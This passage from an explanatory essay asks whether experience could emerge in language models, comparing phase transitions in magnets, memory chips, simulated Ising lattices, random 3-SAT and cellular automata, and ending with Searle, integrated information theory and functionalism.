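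Anderson and others had presented superconductivity as emergent relative to particle physics. Howard's main reply is that entanglement, which needs only two particles, is the clearest example of a whole whose properties are not fixed by its parts. Suppose one pair of particles has spins that always agree when measured along a certain axis, and another pair has spins that always disagree. In both pairs, each particle considered alone has the same state and is equally likely to be up or down, so even complete knowledge of the separate states would not let us tell the pairs apart. Superfluid helium and low-temperature superconductors depend on entanglement among many particles, so Howard concludes that particle physics already contains what makes them special.

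Superconductivity is weakly emergent by the definition used here, so part of his disagreement with Anderson is about words. Entanglement is not a precedent for strong emergence either, because the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum theory, gives the joint state once physicists include the interaction between the particles. But entanglement does show that the separate states of the parts may not fully determine the state of the whole, even in a small, simple system that has crossed no threshold. So a brain's large number of neurons is not, by itself, a reason to expect something new of this kind.

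Howard adds that physicists had no general theory of condensed matter and no adequate explanation of high-temperature superconductors. He argues that if the case for emergence was unsettled there, people should be wary of extending it to minds, over which they have far less theoretical control. The same caution applies to the opposite inference, that experience will be derived from the parts because physicists have derived one collective property after another that way. Those properties were all ways of responding to forces, fields or heat, so their derivations are weak evidence about experience, which may not be that kind of property.

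## Where the comparison breaks down for digital computers

Anyone who expects experience to begin in a language model at some threshold must account for the fact that the model is a program running on a digital computer. Physicists' terms apply differently to the computer's chips, which are physical objects made of many similar parts, than to the program, which consists of numbers that the chips store and change.

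### How a chip stores a bit

A chip's basic parts are transistors, tiny electrical switches joined by wires. Small groups of them form memory cells, each storing one bit, a 0 or a 1. A common type of cell has two inverters in a loop. An inverter turns a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. If the left side of the loop is high, the right side is low, and this keeps the left side high. The opposite arrangement is just as stable.

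The cell obeys an equation very like the magnet's. Measure the voltage v from the midpoint of the supply, on a scale from −1 to +1. An inverter turns v into roughly −tanh(gv), where the gain g is the number of times it magnifies a small voltage. One trip round the loop therefore turns v into

tanh(g tanh(gv))

A voltage v comes back unchanged if v = tanh(gv), which is the mean-field equation for the magnet with the gain g in place of Tc/T. If the gain is below 1, the only solution is zero and the cell stores nothing. With a gain of 2, the cell settles at +0.96 or −0.96. If noise knocks it from +0.96 down to +0.2, the next three trips round the loop raise it to 0.64, 0.94 and then 0.96.

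A memory cell holds its bit through something like symmetry breaking. The circuit favours neither 0 nor 1, but the cell stays in one of them. This is a bifurcation rather than a phase transition, because only two inverters take part. Heat rarely flips the bit because each voltage depends on many electrons. If changing a 0 to a 1 means moving 400 electrons through 0.7 volts, the energy involved is thousands of times kT. By comparison, the barrier in the mean-field magnet of 10,000 spins at 0.9 Tc is 82 kT.

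Main memory, which usually holds a large model's weights while it runs, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip rewrites every bit many times a second, using amplifiers that are loops of two inverters. On a hard disk the symmetry breaking is literal, since each bit is a small patch of metal magnetized in one of two directions.

### Why more memory cells do not make a bigger magnet

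Each spin in a magnet helps hold its neighbours in place, but engineers want memory cells to keep their bits whatever the neighbouring cells contain. Repeatedly accessing one row of main memory can flip bits in nearby rows, an effect called row hammer, which engineers treat as a fault to fix. They also add spare bits so that the machine can detect and correct errors, and most processors run on a clock that gives every voltage time to settle before the next step uses it.

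A chip has a control parameter, its supply voltage. Lowering it reduces the gain of the chip's inverters, and in theory an ideal loop of two inverters at room temperature cannot hold a bit below about 36 millivolts. Real cells fail at higher voltages that differ from cell to cell. Suppose the cells on a chip fail at voltages spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5 volts. Whether the chip has a thousand cells or a billion, half of them will have failed at 0.4 volts, and the failures will spread over 0.2 volts. In a magnet, the temperature range of the transition narrows as spins are added. The chip loses its memory cell by cell and has no collective transition.

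The same reasoning applies to larger AI models. Doubling a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights increases the number of memory cells it fills from 1.6 trillion to 3.2 trillion. The additional cells store bits in the same way as the others, and the additional multiplications go through the same circuits or copies of them. Coupling four spins in a square raised each spin's response to a weak field from 0.10 to 0.35, but a memory cell responds to a signal in the same way whatever the size of the model. If a larger model has a new collective property, it must lie in the values that the cells store and how the program changes them.

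### A magnet inside a computer

A simulation of the Ising magnet makes the difference concrete. Take a square lattice of 1,000 × 1,000 spins and store each spin as one bit, 1 for up and 0 for down. The whole lattice fits in 125 kilobytes. The program repeats four steps:

1. Pick a spin at random.
2. Read its four neighbours and add up their values, counting +1 for up and −1 for down, to get S.
3. Calculate the probability that the spin points up, which is 1/(1 + e^(−2SJ/kT)).
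4. Draw a random number and write a 1 or a 0 accordingly.

The temperature is just another number in the program's memory. Suppose the program starts with all spins up and raises kT slowly from 2J. The table uses the exact solution for an infinite lattice, which closely matches the behavior of a million spins at these temperatures.

| kT, in units of J | Chance that a spin with four "up" neighbours is set to "up" | Magnetization | Memory cells holding a 1 |
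|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 98.2% | 0.91 | 96% |
| 2.2 | 97.4% | 0.78 | 89% |
| 2.25 | 97.2% | 0.67 | 84% |
| 2.3 | 97.0% | about 0 | about 50% |
| 2.5 | 96.1% | about 0 | about 50% |

Between temperatures of 2.25 and 2.3, the rule for a single spin hardly changes, but the magnetization collapses. This is a real transition by physicists' standard, because it gets sharper as the lattice grows. Its width is about 1% of the critical temperature for a lattice of 100 × 100 stored spins and about 0.1% for a lattice of a million.

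The chip does not magnetize or demagnetize when the simulated magnet does, and its own temperature is unrelated to the simulated temperature. Two spins that are neighbours in the lattice may be stored a thousand memory cells apart, and those cells exert no force on each other. They affect each other only because the processor reads one before it writes to the other.

The chip's state does change in one respect, since fewer of its cells hold a 1 after the transition. But this depends on how the programmer stores the spins. Suppose the program compares each spin with its own fixed random bit, stores a 1 if they match and a 0 if they differ, and reverses this when it reads the spin. About half the cells then hold a 1 at every temperature, and the simulated magnet still orders exactly as before. Some memory controllers scramble all data in a similar way to reduce electrical noise.

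| Term | Iron magnet | Chip | Simulated magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | atoms' spins | memory cells and logic circuits | stored spin values |
| Interactions | forces between neighbouring spins | signals along wires | the update rule |
| Control parameter | temperature | supply voltage | a stored number |
| Order parameter | magnetization | none for the chip as a whole | the average of the stored values |
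| Effect of adding parts | sharper transition | more cells that fail over the same range | sharper transition |

For a neural network in training, the parts in the software column are the weights, and the control parameter can be the number of examples per weight. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and those transitions can no longer occur. A language model in use has a temperature setting that determines how strongly the program favours the words with the highest scores. If two candidate words have scores that differ by 2, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 2, 88% at 1 and 98% at 0.5. These probabilities follow the same smooth curve as a single spin in a field. A long text might still change collectively, since each word depends on many earlier ones, like a line of spins with long-range coupling. To establish a phase transition, researchers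 would need an order parameter for the text and evidence that it changes more sharply as the text gets longer.

### Thresholds in random logic problems

Some computational problems also have thresholds, whatever machine solves them. The best studied is in 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition, called a clause, involves three true-or-false variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The list is called a formula, and it is satisfiable if some choice of values meets every clause.

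With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, and each random clause rules out one in eight of them. A formula with α clauses per variable therefore has on average

2ⁿ × (7/8)^(αn)

solutions. This average shrinks towards zero as n grows if α is above 5.19, so almost no large formula beyond that point is satisfiable. The true threshold is lower because a minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raises the average. Methods from the physics of disordered magnets predict about 4.267. At that ratio, formulas with 100 variables have about 230,000 solutions on average, yet many have none.

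Mathematicians have come close to proving the prediction. *The Satisfiability Threshold of Random 3-SAT Is at Least 3.52* proves that formulas with fewer than 3.52 clauses per variable are almost always satisfiable when n is large. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) offers a proof that formulas at 4.268 are almost always unsatisfiable, and formalizes its main comparison in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Ehud Friedgut had already proved that the range of ratios over which formulas change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable shrinks to zero as n grows, but it is still unproved that the location of this range settles at one fixed ratio. For clauses with two variables, *On the Regularity of Random 2-SAT and 3-SAT* (2025) credits two independent proofs that the threshold is exactly 1. *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT*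 (2019) reports a proof of the exact threshold for sufficiently long clauses.

The comparison with physics is close. The number of violated clauses corresponds to energy, and a formula is satisfiable if its lowest energy is zero. According to *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems*, the transition is continuous for clauses of two variables and first-order for clauses of three. *The random K-satisfiability problem* adds that the hardest random formulas lie close to the threshold. Formulas well below the threshold have many solutions, and those well above it soon produce contradictions, but near it a program can assign most of the variables before finding that no values for the last few satisfy the formula.

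But the change at 4.267 is in the proportion of random formulas that have a solution, which doesn't depend on whether anyone tries to solve them. A computer working through formulas with steadily higher ratios would take longest near the threshold, but its circuits would perform the same kinds of operations throughout.

### The edge of chaos in cellular automata

Christopher Langton proposed that cellular automata are best able to compute at a phase transition. An automaton's rule is a table that gives a cell's next state for every possible state of its neighbourhood. If cells in a row are either on or off, and each cell's neighbourhood is itself and the three cells on either side, the table has 128 entries. Langton's parameter λ (lambda) is the fraction of entries that turn the cell on. At λ = 0, every cell is off after one step. As λ rises towards 1/2, typical behaviour changes from fixed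 patterns to repeating ones, then to complicated, long-lived ones, and finally to apparent randomness.

Langton compared the change from frozen to random-looking patterns in cellular automata to the change from solid to fluid, and suggested that automata able to perform complex computations are most likely to lie near the boundary. He reasoned that computation needs both storage and communication. Frozen patterns can store information but not send it far, and random-looking ones scramble it.

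*Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) points out that the averages Langton measured showed no sharp transition. Rules with the same λ can also behave very differently. But William Wootters and Langton found evidence that the transition gets narrower as the number of possible states per cell increases.

Norman Packard tested the idea in 1988 by evolving rules to perform a task. An automaton had to finish with all its cells on if more than half were on at the start, and all off if not. This is hard because each cell's next state depends on only seven cells, but the answer depends on the whole row. Packard used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly keeps the best rules, combines them and makes random changes. It produced rules clustered near λ = 0.23 and 0.83, close to his estimates of the boundary, 0.25 and 0.80.

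Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber ran an experiment similar to Packard's and got a different result (*Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, 1993). They evolved populations of 100 rules for 100 generations, in 30 separate runs, and tested each rule on 300 starting patterns of 149 cells. The final rules clustered near 0.43 and 0.57. About two thirds of Packard's rules were in the regions around the boundary, compared with only 5 of the 3,000 new ones.

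They also explained that good rules for this task should have λ near 1/2 because the task treats "on" and "off" alike. A rule whose table switches cells off more often than on will reduce a slight majority of "on" cells in some starting patterns, which may leave "off" cells in the majority. The best rule known to them, which Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed by hand for another purpose, has λ exactly 1/2 and scored about 0.98 on their test. No evolved rule scored above 0.95.

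Mitchell and colleagues suspected that Packard's result differed because of unreported features of his algorithm, such as a higher mutation rate and regular additions of new random rules, but they were not certain. They claimed to have removed the published experimental support for Langton's version of the link between computation and phase transitions, not to have disproved any such link. They mention that Crutchfield and Young found that the complexity of the patterns produced by a simple equation jumps at the onset of chaos. That equation has only one variable, though, so the jump does not need interacting parts.

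A physicist can heat one magnet through its critical point, but Langton's λ is fixed by an automaton's rule, so changing it means replacing the automaton. Langton's transition is a change in average behaviour across a collection of possible rules, so it gives no reason to expect that a particular computer will enter a new state when it runs a larger program.

The experiment did involve symmetry breaking. In each run, the algorithm found one of two equally good strategies, spreading either large blocks of "on" cells or large blocks of "off" cells. Whichever it found first took over the population, which explains the two clusters. Mitchell and colleagues think this symmetry breaking made it harder for the algorithm to find a better, symmetrical rule.

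### When a higher-level description predicts itself

Software does not need any of these transitions to be a level of description with its own laws. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) begins with a program that runs the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the positions of individual electrons in the transistors. McKenzie calls this kind of independence "closure".

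Rosas and colleagues give it a precise meaning. Take a detailed process and a coarse-grained version of it. The coarse version is closed if its own history predicts its future as well as the complete detailed history does. They also define a causal kind of closure by grouping together all histories that lead to the same predictions. One grouping uses the detailed histories and the other uses the coarse ones. If the two groupings match, then every difference that matters to the coarse process is already visible at the coarse level. They prove that the two kinds of closure always go together. Someone who wants to control a closed process can therefore do so by setting its coarse variables, without arranging the details. (If the detailed description leaves out some of the causes, the result guarantees good prediction but not control.)

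Their simplest physical example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and may cross to the other chamber. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left and a chosen molecule crosses half the time, the number on the left falls with probability 37.5%, rises with probability 12.5% and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left, so the current number is enough to calculate the probabilities for the next one.

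The same analysis of the Ising magnet shows how demanding closure is. Rosas and colleagues prove that the energy is closed, but their proof assumes that swapping any two spins leaves it unchanged. That is true if all spins interact equally, but not on a lattice. In the square of four spins, the energy is 0 when one spin is down, and flipping that spin takes it to −4J. The energy is also 0 when two neighbouring spins are down, but then it stays at 0 whichever spin flips next. The current energy is therefore not enough to predict the future energy. In a large lattice, the current magnetization is nearly enough to predict its future values once the details have settled, but c = a + b is exactly closed because engineers designed the hardware that way.

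Hopfield's memory network also meets the closure condition exactly. The input to each neuron depends only on the network's overlaps with the stored patterns, so if all neurons update together, the current overlaps determine the probabilities of the next ones. This holds for any number of patterns. A network of 1,000 neurons that stores 200 patterns is past its limit and cannot recall them, but its overlaps are still closed. Closure therefore does not require a phase transition, and crossing one need not create or destroy it.

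The definition is also easy to satisfy. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise satisfies it, because nothing predicts noise, and that a constant does too. They propose counting only the distinct computations that different closed descriptions carry out, which makes noise and constants equally trivial. *Large Language Models and Emergence* similarly argues that all engineered systems have to screen off microscopic details, and that people rarely call them emergent, since the screening is there by design.

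Closed descriptions are common even in systems that nobody designed to have them. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) searched for them among the 256 simplest automata, in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two immediate neighbours. They grouped cells into blocks, assigned each block a single state, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. The blocks do so if running the automaton and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule.

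Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random in detail but are easy to predict at a coarser scale. A cell is on at the next step only if all three cells in its neighbourhood are on, or if the cell itself is off and exactly one of its two neighbours is on. Suppose we group the cells in threes and call a block "on" only if all three of its cells are on. Three adjacent "on" cells can come only from five adjacent "on" cells one step earlier, and so from nine adjacent "on" cells three steps earlier. A block is therefore on after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were on at the start. This means the blocks follow rule 128, under which every "on" region shrinks from its edges.

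Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one such description for 240 of the 256 rules. They suspect they missed the other 16 for lack of computing power. Their successes include rule 110, which can carry out any computation, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable. But the predictable description they give for it is trivial, because it tracks a string of cells that never appears after the first step. A more interesting case is another universal automaton, by Albert and Culik, which has a coarse version that tracks three kinds of lasting structure. An undecidable system can thus have predictable large-scale behaviour, which limits what the undecidability of lattices implies about emergence.

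A single automaton often has several valid coarse descriptions. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which are valid and that the observer chooses among them.

### Physical causes or software variables

The simulated magnet raises the question of whether experience is more like magnetization or the transition in the stored numbers. Searle answers that a simulated brain would no more be conscious than a simulated rainstorm would leave anyone wet. He thinks brains cause experience through their physical powers, and that following a program is not enough. He has also argued that computation is not a physical feature of a machine, because people decide which voltages count as 1s and 0s.

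Integrated information theory reaches a similar conclusion by another route, since it assigns Φ to physical parts according to how they influence one another. The two units that copy each other have a Φ of two bits. If a computer simulates them, each unit becomes a number in a memory cell, and between updates each cell only keeps its own state, like the pair with a Φ of zero. The processor also influences the cells, so the whole machine's Φ need not be zero, but it depends on the machine's wiring and not on the system being simulated. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist and one of Rosas's co-authors, gives another reason for doubt, arguing that experience probably depends on being alive, with a body that constantly maintains itself, and that brains have no clean division between software and hardware.

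Functionalists reply that some simulations are the real thing. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculator does add, and a Hopfield network recalls a memory whether its neurons are circuits or numbers in a program. If pain is a state that does a certain job, a program whose variables do that job has pain, and a transition among those variables is real enough for the functionalist's account of mind. A functionalist can also cite closure against Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer's interpretation. People may choose which description to use, but whether its variables predict their own future values is a fact about the machine. The scrambled magnet supports this, because its magnetization governs what the program does next even though it can be recovered only with the right pattern.

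Closure does not settle whether a digital computer could have experience, though. Rosas and colleagues say that, on their account, the same macroscopic process can run on different microscopic systems but is not in principle independent of its substrate, because the causal relations among the parts determine which processes they can support. And if closure were enough for experience, the number of molecules in a chamber would qualify, since it can be closed too. A functionalist therefore needs a further condition, such as a particular role in perception and action, and that condition, rather than the transition, would explain why a system has experience.

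The comparison with solidity favours Searle here. Solidity is a physical response to force, and a simulated block of ice cannot hold up a real coin. So anyone who thinks experience literally emerges the way solidity does should not expect a simulated brain to have it. Functionalists need to compare experience to something like recall, which a system has whenever its states are related in the right way. Physics does not show which comparison is right, because the same equations describe the transition in the iron and in the program.

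These arguments apply to digital computers, not to silicon in general. Engineers can build a network whose units are circuits that affect one another directly through currents, with no processor reading and writing numbers. Such a device could undergo a true collective transition. Under integrated information theory, it could have a much higher Φ than a digital computer running the same network. Seth would still ask whether it was alive, and a functionalist would see no relevant difference between the two machines.
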